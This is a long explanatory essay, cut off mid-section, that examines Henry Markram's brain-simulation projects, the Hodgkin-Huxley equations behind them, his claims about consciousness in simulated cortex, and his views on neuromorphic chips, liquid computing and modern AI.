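# Henry Markram on simulated brains, consciousness and machine intelligence

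## Who Henry Markram is and what his projects simulated

Henry Markram is a South African-born Israeli neuroscientist and a professor at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project, which built detailed computer models of rodent brain tissue. He later conceived the Human Brain Project, a European programme that set out to do the same for the human brain. Since the mid-2000s he has made large public claims about simulated brains, including that one might have a mind. For much of that time, his teams were simulating a small piece of the cortex of a young rat.

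### From paired recordings to digital brains

Markram began as an experimenter. He told the business publication The Innovator, in its January 2026 *Interview Of The Week*, that he had wanted to go into psychiatry but decided that treating anybody properly would require understanding the brain, and that this would require building one. He took his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1991 and then joined the Heidelberg laboratory of Bert Sakmann, who had won a Nobel Prize for the patch clamp, a way of recording from a single cell through a very fine glass pipette.

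These cells are neurons. Each has a cell body, branches called dendrites that collect signals, and a long fibre called the axon that sends them. The signal it sends is a spike, or action potential, a jump of about a tenth of a volt across the cell's outer membrane that lasts a few thousandths of a second. An axon meets another neuron at a synapse, where an arriving spike usually releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage.

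Markram patched several connected neurons at once, so he could make one fire and watch what happened in the others. His best-known result from this period is that when one neuron regularly fires just before another that it feeds, the synapse between them gets stronger. Inputs that don't predict the receiving cell's spikes lose influence. Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström (2012), in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, trace the start of the field to this work and a parallel theoretical study. They also point to earlier timing experiments by others and acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from tissue in a dish. Whether Markram was the first to make paired recordings is less clear than some profiles suggest. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) calls him the first scientist to patch two living neurons simultaneously, in 1994, but Markram (2006) credits Alexandra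 Thomson with the first paired recordings in the neocortex, citing a 1988 paper.

He moved to EPFL in 2002. On 1 July 2005, EPFL's Brain Mind Institute and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project, which used one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. The Swiss government became the main funder, and the project ran until the end of 2024.

The Human Brain Project was a separate and much larger project, though people often confuse the two. Markram's team and other European groups proposed it in 2010, and the European Commission chose it in January 2013 as one of two flagship research programmes. In 2014 a change of focus that cut much of cognitive neuroscience prompted an open letter of protest, which eventually drew more than 800 signatures. In February 2015 the project's board disbanded the three-person executive committee on which Markram sat, as Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create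 an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) recounts. A restructuring in 2016 shifted the programme towards shared research infrastructure. It closed in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain, after receiving €607 million of a promised €1 billion.

Markram also co-founded inait, a Swiss company that has worked since 2018 on turning brain models into commercial AI. In 2025 he and his wife, the neuroscientist Kamila Markram, launched the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that gives researchers access to Blue Brain's software and data.

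### The piece of brain they chose

Markram treats the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, as one basic circuit repeated many times. This circuit is called the neocortical column. In the rat it is a cylinder about half a millimetre across and one and a half to two millimetres tall, with roughly 10,000 neurons. If the same circuit does repeat, a good model of one column can serve as a template for the others. Markram planned to "mature" the model to study development and "evolve" it to study other species.

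Markram chose to model the rat for practical reasons. His team simulated a two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Neurons are easiest to see under the microscope at that age, and his laboratory had already spent ten years recording from them. Mice offered better genetic tools, but Markram judged their neurons too small for the dendrite recordings he needed. Cats and primates would have required an impossible number of new experiments.

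The model also needed data on ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close to let through particular charged atoms, such as sodium or potassium. Published measurements contradicted each other too much to use. The journalist Jonah Lehrer reported in *Out of the Blue* (Seed magazine, 2008) that the team therefore engineered hamster cells to carry one channel type each and had a robot record from them around the clock.

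### How the simulation works

In Markram's procedure, software has to build the simulated tissue before a simulation can run. It repairs digitised neuron shapes that were damaged when the brain tissue was sliced, and generates thousands of statistical variants of them. It then gives each neuron a set of ion channels and adjusts their numbers until the cell fires like a recorded cell of its type. Next it packs the neurons into their layers and finds every point where an axon touches a dendrite. According to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, a volume the size of a pinhead contains about a billion of these touches, and biological rules reduce them to some 40 million places where a synapse can form.

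To compute what a neuron does, the software cuts it into short lengths called compartments, each small enough to treat as having a single voltage. Lehrer gives 400 per neuron. A later version of the model comes out close to that: the figures in Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *CoreNEURON*, work out at about 450. (Markram's 2006 article had spoken of tens of thousands, so the working model was a good deal coarser than his early description of what accuracy required.)

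The voltage in each compartment follows an equation of the type that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in 1952 from the giant axon of the squid. For a compartment inside a network it looks like this:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L) - I_{syn} + I_{axial}$$

$V$ is the voltage across the membrane and $t$ is time, so the left side describes how fast the voltage changes. $C$ is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge. The larger it is, the more slowly a given current changes the voltage. The next three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant "leak" that stands for everything else. In each, $g$ is the conductance, or how easily current passes when all channels of that kind are open. $E$ is the voltage at which the flow of that ion reverses direction, about +50 millivolts for sodium and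 −77 for potassium.

The letters $m$, $h$ and $n$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how far the channels' gates are open. Sodium flows when both $m$ and $h$ are high, potassium when $n$ is. $I_{syn}$ is the current through any synapses on the compartment, and $I_{axial}$ is the current arriving from neighbouring compartments, which depends on how their voltages differ. The gates have an equation of their own, the same for all three (write $x$ for any of them):

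$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x_0(V)-x}{\tau_x(V)}$$

At a given voltage each gate drifts towards a resting value $x_0$, and $\tau_x$ sets how long the drift takes.

These differences in speed produce a spike. When an input raises the voltage, the $m$ gates respond first, sodium rushes in, and the voltage climbs further, which opens more $m$ gates. The slower $h$ gates then shut the sodium off while the equally slow $n$ gates let potassium out, and the voltage falls back below where it started. The equations contain no explicit threshold or instruction to fire, but in the worked example in EPFL's *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, a page from Gerstner and Kistler's 2002 textbook, a one-millisecond pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre sets off a full spike and a pulse of 6.9 does not.

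Blue Brain's neurons carry more kinds of channel than the squid's, but the form of the calculation is the same. The program, an adapted version of a long-established simulator called NEURON, advances the whole tissue by 25 millionths of a second at a time. At each step, as Kumbhar and colleagues describe, it does five things:

1. It delivers spikes that are due to arrive, switching on the synapses they reach.
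2. It adds up the channel and synapse currents in every compartment.
3. It solves for all the new voltages.
4. It updates the gates and the state of each synapse.
5. It checks which neurons have crossed their firing criterion and schedules their spikes for delivery, after a delay that depends on the length of axon to be travelled.

The simulation repeats its calculations 40,000 times for each second of simulated tissue activity. One neuron takes about 20,000 differential equations, so a circuit of 31,000 neurons requires more than 600 million equations per step.

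The model Markram described to journalists in 2008 had about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. According to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, the version his team published in 2015 had 31,346 neurons of 55 shapes, all still based on the two-week-old rat. A later reconstruction of the same cortical area has about 4.2 million neurons, though researchers often run only part of it. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, from October 2025, used about 210,000. Markram co-wrote the paper on the larger model's physiology, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026).

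It is less clear how far the work got beyond the cortex. The Blue Brain Project's closing list of what its algorithms can do includes simulating "the whole mouse brain". Its *Press Resources* gives totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled, fewer than the project's FAQ had given for a mouse brain, which was around 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses. In January 2026 Markram was more modest, saying they had built parts of the mouse and rat brains and small pieces of the human one.

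### Copy the biology and the function should follow

The equations above cover channels, membranes and synapses. Markram deliberately left out seeing, remembering and deciding. He complained to Lehrer that most modellers start from a function they want, such as recognising objects, and look for a program that performs it, so a hundred modellers would produce a hundred different programs. In his 2006 article, he likewise argued that because there are always many ways to engineer a function, a program's success at a task doesn't show how the brain does it. He therefore programs in no functions, which should appear by themselves if the copy is good enough.

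All his later claims about simulated brains depend on this premise, which he has held for two decades. In 2008 he told Lehrer, "If we build this brain right, it will do everything." In 2026 he said that inait's name is a pun on "innate", because most human intelligence is innate and "you don't have to engineer it."

Markram draws on his best precedent, the Hodgkin–Huxley spike, in which two kinds of ion channel, each following its own simple rule, together produce a behaviour that neither has alone. He expects the same to happen at each higher level, from channels to cells, from cells to circuits and from circuits to a whole brain. But the spike doesn't show that perception will emerge the same way, because physiologists already knew what behaviour they were looking for and could check it against a real axon.

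The method also fits parts of the model to experimental data, so only network behaviour beyond the fitted targets can count as emergent. The software tunes each model neuron to fire like a recorded one, which makes its firing pattern partly an input. *The Blue Brain Project* (Schürmann, Hill and Markram, 2007) reports that the finished column was also calibrated against experiments in repeated rounds.

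The premise also has a weak and a strong version. The Blue Brain Project reported that a close enough copy "naturally behaves like the real brain tissue", a claim about electrical activity that researchers can test in a laboratory. Markram's claim about "everything" is much broader, and activity that looks right in a slice of cortex is only a small part of the evidence needed to support it.

### Simulation and emulation

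Markram distinguishes between simulation and emulation, terms that other people often use interchangeably. In his usage, a simulation is software in which a computer calculates what a neuron's voltage would be and stores the result as a number. An emulation is hardware that itself behaves like a neuron, such as a silicon chip in which a real voltage rises and falls as the membrane's would. This can confuse readers familiar with the literature on mind uploading, where "whole brain emulation" usually means a very faithful copy in software, which Markram would call a simulation.

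Blue Brain was a simulation in Markram's sense, though his early descriptions blur the line between simulation and emulation. In 2006 he wrote that "processors are converted into neurons" and the messages between them into axons. He was describing how the work was divided. Each processor was an ordinary chip doing arithmetic, and it was assigned one neuron's equations. Emulation became an ambition later, when the Human Brain Project's proposal included carrying the brain's computational abilities over into new computing technologies.

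### Where his statements come from

Markram's views on minds and machines are scattered over sources of very uneven quality. His talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford on 22 July 2009 contains his ten-year forecast. Some interviews were cut and tidied by an editor, including the one in The Innovator and a three-part series introduced by Technology Networks' *Simulating the Brain*. Other sources include a written interview, some film footage, and his projects' web pages. The footage and the recorded talk are the best evidence of what he said, but not always of what he would defend on reflection, for which a written answer or a signed article is better.

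Magazine profiles need the most care because the writer's words appear alongside the subject's. Lehrer himself wrote "Consciousness is a binary code; the self is a loop of electricity," though it reads like Markram. Lehrer also describes the virtual dendrites reaching out to each other as the model ran, but no dendrites grow during a run in the procedure Markram published. The software places finished neurons and their synapses before the first time step, and the learning rules change the synapses afterwards.

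Project pages are unsigned, have many possible authors, and represent an institution with funders. Blue Brain's FAQ states that simulating consciousness "never has been" a goal and that nobody can say whether a digital model could be conscious. When Lehrer asked Markram in 2008 whether a properly built brain would also have self-consciousness, he answered, "When I say everything, I mean everything." The two statements are compatible, because a project's goals may well exclude its founder's speculations. But quoting the FAQ as Markram's opinion would make him sound far more cautious than he was, and quoting Markram as the project's position would be just as misleading.

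## Could a simulated brain perceive or be conscious?

Markram's 2009 TED talk contains his fullest case that simulated tissue could perceive something. In a weak sense, an animal perceives a wall if it picks up information about the wall and uses it to avoid a collision. In a stronger sense, it perceives the wall only if there is something it is like for the animal to see it, which is what "conscious" means in this debate. Markram moves between these senses without saying so, which causes most of the problems with his argument.

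### From the horizon moon to electrical objects

Markram (2009), in *A brain in a supercomputer*, presented his idea as one theory of the brain among many, and said that simulation now made it testable. The argument has five steps:

1. The brain builds a version of the universe and projects it around us like a bubble. This bubble is what we perceive.
2. The brain builds it by making countless inferences, which Markram calls "decisions". Without them nobody could see, think or feel.
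3. When something stimulates a column of neocortex, "electrical objects" appear in it, and these hold all the information about the stimulus.
4. Researchers can take the positions of these objects in the brain and project them into "perceptual space".
5. They will then be able to step inside the reality that this piece of brain creates.

His main evidence for the second step is that the moon looks huge on the horizon. He says that our bubble doesn't stretch 380,000 kilometres, so we compare the moon with nearby buildings and decide that it must be big. Psychologists still disagree about what causes this illusion, but it supports his point because the moon's image in the eye is no larger at the horizon than overhead, so the extra size must come from the brain.

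Markram's other example is a person opening a door and making thousands of decisions about the room's height, walls and contents. He says that 99 percent of what we see is inferred this way. He gives no source for the figure, but the general idea that seeing involves inference is respectable and goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century.

Markram also asks how people could share a reality when no two brains have the same neurons in the same places. When his team varied the number, shape and position of the model's neurons, individual connections changed but the overall pattern of wiring didn't. He concluded that members of a species share "the same fabric". This may help explain why two brains process a scene in similar ways, but it can't show that the scene looks the same to both.

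Markram didn't mention on stage that he had written about the electrical objects before. His 2006 article listed a "dendritic object theory" among the ideas that Blue Brain could explore, citing his own conference abstract from the year before. According to this theory, three-dimensional patterns of voltage form continuously across the dendrites of many neurons, and spikes serve to maintain them. In a February 2010 interview, Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains*, Markram said that most neuroscientists look for perception in spikes, but that spikes only reflect it. He said the representation itself is in the dendrites, before the signal reaches the cell body.

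A simulation is a good place to look for such patterns, since it calculates the voltage in every compartment of every dendrite, which no laboratory can record. But Markram was looking for something he had already proposed, and in the talk he offered no comparison that could have counted against his proposal. For example, he didn't say whether different stimuli produced different objects, or whether the objects contained any information that the spikes didn't.

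### What finding the rose would show

Markram asked the audience, "Where is the rose?" He argued that if we stimulate the column with a picture, the picture has to be somewhere inside it. The rose is best taken as an illustration, because he never said that his team had shown the column one, and the column they had modelled came from the part of the cortex that handles touch.

As a claim about information, his reasoning is nearly right. The standard measure of how much a response reveals about a stimulus is their mutual information:

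$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$$

$S$ is the stimulus and $R$ the response. $H(S)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the stimulus beforehand, in bits, and $H(S \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the response. Suppose an experimenter picks one of eight pictures at random, so that the uncertainty is three bits. If the column's electrical pattern identifies the picture every time, no uncertainty remains and the pattern carries all three bits. (In practice noise would destroy some of them, so "all the information" is a stronger claim than Markram's reasoning supports.)

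The formula describes what an observer could work out from the pattern, given enough examples of which pattern goes with which picture. It doesn't show whether the pattern means anything to the column. A camera's memory card carries the same three bits, and nobody thinks the card sees a rose. The final step of the argument, where we enter "the reality that is created by this machine", assumes that the pattern does mean something to the column.

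The rose example also fits badly with the rest of Markram's theory. If 99 percent of what we see doesn't come in through the eyes, then recovering the picture from the column recovers at most the other one percent. To find perception in his sense, researchers would need to find the inferences. They could keep a stimulus the same, change its surroundings, and check whether the column's activity tracks the object's apparent size rather than its actual size. A column that passed would be doing more than storing its input, but this wouldn't show that it experienced anything, since plenty of ordinary software also draws inferences from images.

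Markram said that his team hadn't trained the column to create any specific reality. Elsewhere in the talk, he compared the neocortex to a grand piano with a million keys, which takes years to master. By his account, the simulated column lacked the learning that perception requires.

### The robot rat and the film of its experience

A year before the talk, Markram had described a better test to Lehrer. He expected to have a model of a complete rat brain within two years and planned to load it into a robotic rat, which he was already discussing with a Japanese company. The model's connections would change in response to what the robot sensed, as a living rat's do. "If the robotic rat just bumps into walls, then we've got a problem," he said. This would test perception in the weaker sense, because the robot would have to use what it sensed to avoid the walls.

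He also wanted to make a film of what the rat experienced. According to Lehrer, the team would first match the sensations entering the robot with the voltages in its simulated cells, then have a computer run the matching in reverse, turning voltages into a first-person movie. Markram meant this as an answer to philosophers such as Thomas Nagel, who argued that we cannot learn what it is like to have a brain from physical facts about it, however many we have. "We should be able to experience the experiences of another mind," Markram said.

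The film wouldn't do that. Its makers would build it by pairing brain activity with recorded inputs, so at best it would reproduce those inputs, like footage from a camera on the robot's head. The audience would only experience watching a film. Nagel could accept every technical step and still object.

When the Human Brain Project was a finalist for its European grant, Markram said in Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* that a finished model would still have to learn to sense, act and make decisions. It would learn first in a virtual body in a virtual world, and in slow motion even on a computer capable of a billion billion calculations a second. Robots would come later, once his team could simplify the models enough to put them on chips. He added that no one knew how much detail a model needs to support cognition.

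The virtual body was also hard to build. Noah Hutton followed Blue Brain for ten years for his documentary *In Silico*. In scenes from 2015, according to the transcript hosted by Film Platform, the team is trying to build a mouse avatar that could find its way through a maze. A member of the robotics group explains that a real arm sags slightly under its own weight, while a simulated arm stays perfectly stiff unless someone does the difficult work of making it bend. By the end of filming, Blue Brain had a model of the mouse neocortex with 10 million neurons, but no full mouse brain in a body that could show any behaviour.

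Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the 2014 open letter against the Human Brain Project's direction, told Hutton that he had once hoped to compare an artificial rat brain with the real rats in his laboratory by giving them the same tasks. He said that nobody in the project was talking about doing that.

### What Markram has said about consciousness

Markram became more careful in his statements about consciousness, but he made some of the important qualifications at the start.

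Markram ended his 2006 article by predicting that Blue Brain would help to "generate new theories of consciousness", which doesn't require the model to be conscious. In 2008 he went much further, telling Lehrer that a correctly built brain would do "everything", self-consciousness included. His reason was that consciousness is "just a massive amount of information being exchanged" by brain cells, and he didn't see why a precise model of that information wouldn't generate a conscious mind. But in the same conversation he said that failure would be just as interesting, perhaps more so, because researchers would then have to ask what they were missing.

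In the 2010 interview he compared consciousness to a liquid turning into a gas, or a machine that runs faster and faster until it is suddenly flying. He believed that consciousness emerges as a new phase, and thought the project might find out how much detail that takes. If so, we can infer little about a whole brain from an unconscious column, because the whole brain might be past the threshold. But until someone can say where the threshold lies, a defender of this view can explain any failure to produce consciousness by saying that the simulation hasn't reached it.

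He also told Discover that making the model more biologically realistic had an encouraging and unexpected result. The model began to produce gamma oscillations, rhythmic activity at 40 to 80 cycles per second, which no one had programmed in. He mentioned a famous theory, probably the one Francis Crick and Christof Koch published in 1990, that these rhythms bind separate features into one perception and so form the basis of consciousness. He immediately added that he didn't think Blue Brain was conscious.

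So Markram didn't treat the rhythm as sufficient. It wasn't new in a model either. His 2006 article cites a 2005 paper by Roger Traub and colleagues on a single-column network model that produced gamma oscillations. Their appearance in Blue Brain is some evidence that the team had the circuit's electrical behaviour roughly right, but it would be hard to conclude more than that.

Two other remarks from around this time are more tentative. In a written interview with Sander Olson, from about 2009 or 2010, Markram said that awareness may emerge in a simulation if it depends on physical elements that we can measure. He also asked whether a simulated reality is identical to the reality it simulates. In early footage from *In Silico*, he describes a model with all the properties of consciousness, calls it "a simulation of consciousness", and asks, without answering, "Is it really conscious?"

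The writer Joern Pallensen later asked Markram by email about the "everything" quotation. Pallensen (2012) reports in *Did the Universe evolve the “Blue Brain Project”* that Markram said people had misunderstood it, and that he had meant everything we can measure should go into one unifying model. This is hard to reconcile with Lehrer's article, where the sentence is about what the brain model will *do* and the follow-up question is about self-consciousness. The rest of Markram's reply is more convincing, because it matches what he had told Lehrer about failure. He wrote that if consciousness emerges from a model with all the detail we can measure, we will understand how the brain produces it, and if it doesn't, we will know that it takes more. Pallensen took this to mean that Blue Brain will become self-aware, which Markram hadn't said.

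That plan works only if someone can tell whether consciousness has emerged. Markram made this harder in the same exchange when he said he doubted that consciousness was needed to guide anything at a lower level and called it "a consequence". If consciousness doesn't guide the neurons, a simulation, conscious or not, could match every spike and movement of the rat, so a robot that avoided walls would not show whether consciousness had emerged.

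Richard Walker, the Human Brain Project's spokesman, told Greguric in a 2015 interview that the project's models would definitely reproduce the neural states that go with consciousness, such as the synchrony between brain areas that disappears under anaesthesia (*Richard Walker, Human Brain Project*, 2017). But he admitted that he didn't know how to test whether this would make the models conscious.

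The most cautious statement is in the Blue Brain Project's later FAQ, which mentions results from 2022. The project wrote that consciousness was never a goal. It added that if consciousness requires only the basic interactions between neurons, a model of them might show something that looks like consciousness, but if every atomic interaction matters, a simulation is unlikely for decades or even centuries. In either case, the project wrote, "simulating consciousness is not the same as consciousness itself".

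In 2008 Markram saw no reason why an accurate model wouldn't be conscious, but by about 2010 he was asking whether a simulation is the same as the real thing. The unsigned FAQ answers no, a few lines after stating that no one can really answer the question.

### From a copied brain to a conscious one

Markram never set out his reasoning about consciousness as a formal argument, but his remarks fit together into one:

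1. Consciousness depends entirely on physical processes in the brain.
2. Researchers can measure all the processes that matter, at whatever level of detail turns out to be necessary.
3. A computer can calculate those processes accurately enough to reproduce how each state of the brain leads to the next.
4. If a brain is conscious, then any system that reproduces this sequence of states is conscious too, whatever the system consists of.
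5. Therefore an accurate enough simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Markram accepts that consciousness is physical, since he told Lehrer that there is nothing inherently mysterious about the mind. He treats the necessary level of detail as unknown. In 2006 he noted that a supercomputer simulating every atomic collision took days to cover a millionth of a second of a single protein folding. If consciousness depended on detail that fine, the argument might be sound but have no practical use.

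Markram wavered on the remaining premise, that reproducing the states is enough whatever the material. He more or less asserted it when he called consciousness an exchange of information, but he cast doubt on it when he asked whether a simulated reality is identical to the real one.

### Does a simulated storm get anything wet?

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who had reviewed Blue Brain for the Swiss government, rejects that premise in *In Silico*. He thinks it plausible that computers will be able to simulate a human brain by 2030, but argues that a computer can't produce consciousness by calculating. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make the inside of the computer wet, and a simulated black hole doesn't pull in the astrophysicist running the simulation. In the same way, Koch says, a computer could simulate all the behaviour that goes with consciousness without being conscious.

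(Walker had told Greguric that Koch believed computers could be conscious, so either Walker misunderstood him or Koch changed his mind. His views may have moved again since the film. Hartmann (2026), in *Follow the Evidence*, describes him rethinking consciousness at a recent symposium.)

A functionalist, someone who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, can reply that simulating some processes also carries them out. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding two and two gives a real answer, and a simulated chess player plays real chess. Rain has to act on physical surfaces to make them wet, but addition only needs the right steps in the right order, whatever carries them out. If consciousness is like addition in this way, a good enough simulation of a brain is conscious.

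Both sides argue by analogy, and each assumes that consciousness is like its chosen examples. Koch's storm shows that simulating something doesn't always produce it, while the calculator shows that it sometimes does. To decide between them, we'd need to know whether consciousness depends only on how a system's states are organised or also on what the system physically is. We can't learn that by making the simulation more accurate.

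Functionalists also use a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout, including everything they said about their own experience. If their consciousness faded, they would go on sincerely describing vivid colours they no longer saw, and would never notice the loss. Many people find this too strange to believe, and conclude that consciousness depends on how the brain is organised.

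I find the thought experiment persuasive only up to a point, because the replacement parts have to pass real currents to real neighbours, which makes them emulations in Markram's sense. Blue Brain was a simulation, so someone could accept the thought experiment for a silicon neuron and still agree with Koch about the supercomputer.

Researchers still disagree about the calculator analogy's assumption that brains compute. In December 2026, two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated whether brains "compute" cognition at all, in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026). The neuroscientist Anil Seth leans away from functionalism, arguing in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If so, even a perfect calculation of a brain's activity could leave out consciousness.

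Jaan Aru, who studies natural and artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, argues in The Transmitter's *Modern AI is simply no match for the complexity* that the brain processes signals at every scale at once, from molecules to whole brain areas, and that this processing is inseparable from the material that carries it out. Markram would agree about the many scales, which is close to his own reason for modelling neurons in such detail. But the claim that processing is inseparable from its material counts against any software copy. Aru also names features that consciousness may require, including loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and a way of combining signals within dendrites. The column Markram showed at TED had detailed dendrites, but it was a piece of cortex without a thalamus, so it lacked those loops.

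## How he relates brain simulation to artificial intelligence and neuromorphic computing

Markram has usually presented brain simulation as a rival to artificial intelligence. In an interview with Sander Olson around 2010, he said that Blue Brain's philosophy was nearly the opposite of AI's, which starts from a task rather than from brain tissue. He also predicted that Blue Brain's models, and simpler versions of them, would gradually replace all of AI.

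Even if a copied brain did everything a brain does, this prediction could fail, because engineers might get the same abilities sooner by another route. So far that is roughly what has happened. In the World Economic Forum's *How copying the brain is changing computing*, from 2015, Markram called deep learning, which trains layers of very simplified neurons on examples, "a powerful tool". He contrasted it with "brain derived design", an approach he thought was just emerging, which would copy the brain as accurately as possible. Deep learning went on to produce the leading AI systems of 2026, and reconstructions of rat cortex played no visible part in them.

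He needed the simpler versions partly because of cost. In 2008 he estimated for Lehrer that simulating a human brain on the chips of the day would use about $3 billion of electricity a year, while the brain itself runs on about 25 watts. A simulation that expensive would not be a practical replacement for ordinary software.

### Neuron-like chips

Neuromorphic computing, which uses circuits modelled on neurons and synapses, might lower the cost. Markram thought little of neuron-like chips when he spoke to Olson, but about two years later he made them part of his case for the Human Brain Project.

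Markram (2012) made that case in Scientific American while the project was still competing for its European grant. One of his two main reasons for building a simulated brain was medical, and the other was that conventional computing was running into an energy limit. He expected the first computer capable of a billion billion operations a second to need about 20 megawatts, a million times as much as the brain uses. The project would use its simulations to find out how the brain runs on so little power, and would print brain circuits on silicon. After it won the grant, he told the supercomputing site TOP500 (2013) that neuromorphic computing was one of six technology platforms that would share 60 percent of the budget.

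The two positions are only partly consistent. If Markram disliked the existing chips because their designers had guessed at the biology, it made sense to build a detailed simulation first and base chip designs on it. But his 2012 plan also built on two existing European systems, BrainScaleS and SpiNNaker, whose neurons were far simpler than Blue Brain's. SpiNNaker also wasn't an emulation in his sense, because it used ordinary digital processors to calculate what neurons would do.

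The comparison with the brain's 20 watts is also weaker than it looks. Markram needed the 20-megawatt machine to calculate the brain's electrical activity in detail, and an intelligent task may require far less calculation. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person on a tiny fraction of a watt. But energy use is a real problem, and researchers are still pursuing neuromorphic hardware as a solution. In The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), Mihai Petrovici explains how this hardware could make both AI and brain simulations faster while using less power.

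### Liquid computing

Markram's most precise work on how brains compute came before Blue Brain. In *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*, Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002) asked how a circuit could do anything useful if its activity never settles down. They compared such a circuit to a pond. The ripples at any moment carry traces of all the pebbles recently dropped in, so an observer who could read the ripples could work out what had fallen in and when.

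In their model, an input $u(t)$ disturbs a network with many internal loops, which they call the liquid. The liquid's state at that moment is $x(t)$, and a readout turns the state into an output $y(t)$:

$$x(t) = (Lu)(t), \qquad y(t) = f(x(t))$$

$L$ stands for how the liquid transforms the whole history of the input. The readout $f$ has no memory and depends only on the liquid's present state. Training changes the readout but not the liquid.

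A liquid with two parts can show how this works. Suppose each part's value jumps by 1 when a pulse arrives and then decays. The first value, $x_1$, halves every 10 milliseconds, and the second, $x_2$, halves every 20. One pulse may have arrived 20 milliseconds ago, and another may be arriving now. The readouts have to detect which of these happened.

| Pulses | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $4(x_2-x_1)$ | $2x_1-x_2$ |
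|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Now only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 ms ago only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The readout $4(x_2-x_1)$ equals 1 exactly when there was a pulse 20 milliseconds ago, and $2x_1-x_2$ equals 1 exactly when there is one now. Both readouts use the same state, so one liquid can serve many tasks at once. Training would find these weights from examples.

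The second part matters even though $x_1$ alone differs in all four cases. No weighted version of $x_1$ could detect the earlier pulse, because it would have to give 1 for the values 0.25 and 1.25 but 0 for 0 and 1. Adding parts that react differently makes such information easier to read out, which is why Maass and colleagues thought the great variety of neurons and synapses in the cortex might be useful.

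They tested the idea on a simulated circuit of 135 simplified neurons with random connections. In one test, the input was one second of spikes divided into four segments, each a noisy copy of one of two patterns. When it ended, four readouts had to identify the pattern behind each segment. The readouts could recover information from several hundred milliseconds earlier, although each neuron's memory lasted only about 30 milliseconds. When the team replaced synapses whose strength depended on recent activity with fixed ones, the readouts did much worse on every segment but the last. So at least one biological detail improved the circuit's computation, as Markram would expect.

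Maass and colleagues also proved a theorem about rules that turn an input history into an output. It applies to any rule that responds in the same way whenever the input comes and whose memory fades, so that the distant past has almost no effect on the present output. If the available liquid parts can distinguish any two input histories, and the available readouts are flexible enough, some combination of them can approximate the rule as closely as desired.

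Markram has gone further, saying that such a computer can solve any problem in real time. But the paper claims universal power only "in a very specific sense", and the converse of its theorem, which it also states, rules out his broader claim. With continuous readouts, these machines can approximate only rules that meet the two conditions. They can't report whether an alarm has ever rung, for example, because the answer may depend on something that happened years ago. In the two-part liquid above, a pulse shrinks within 200 milliseconds to about a thousandth of its original size in the slower part and a millionth in the faster one, and a little noise would hide both traces. The theorem also doesn't specify how big the liquid must be, or guarantee that training will find the right readout.

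Herbert Jaeger discovered similar ideas independently, and the wider field is now called reservoir computing. According to *Reservoir Computing* (2025), researchers use it both as a machine-learning tool and as a model of the brain. In one model of language learning, the prefrontal cortex is the reservoir and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, is the readout.

Liquid computing fits awkwardly with Markram's plan to replace AI by copying the brain. The 2002 paper points out that the details of the liquid don't matter as long as it separates the relevant inputs, and suggests that cheap and even partly faulty analogue circuits might be enough. If the cortex computes this way, engineers wouldn't need to copy it neuron by neuron to get its computing power. The readouts also need training for each task, whereas Markram says nobody has to engineer innate intelligence.

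### Predictable people

By 2020 deep learning had beaten the world's best Go players, which unsettled people. In *The Markram Interviews Part One*, Markram told Ruairi Mackenzie that modern AI automates predictable functions. He thought we fear it because we are shocked to find how many of our own abilities are predictable, and "we are afraid that nothing we do is special". He expected the shock to wear off and more interesting questions about intelligence to follow.

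The first part is hard to disprove, because once a machine can do something, we can always say the task must have been predictable. To make it testable, Markram would have to name in advance some abilities that AI can't automate, and in that interview he didn't.

The second part may describe how some people feel, but it doesn't address whether AI is dangerous. Someone who worries that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals isn't worried about being special. If people really are so predictable, that might be a reason for more concern, since a system that can predict people well can manipulate them more easily.

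### Observers and participants

In his January 2026 interview with The Innovator, Markram described current AI as an observer that learns correlations, and so "captures knowledge, but it doesn't understand it". He contrasted this with a brain, which learns cause and effect by growing up in the world and taking part in it. He said inait, the company he co-founded, had spent about seven years in secrecy and had solved how the brain does this.

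The distinction between correlation and cause is real and important. Suppose that storms follow on 10 percent of all days, but on 80 percent of days when a barometer reads low. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = 0.8, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.1$$

The first number is the chance of a storm when you see a low reading. The second is the chance of a storm when you push the needle down yourself, which doesn't affect the weather. Watching the barometer gives you only the first number, while moving the needle and waiting gives you the second.

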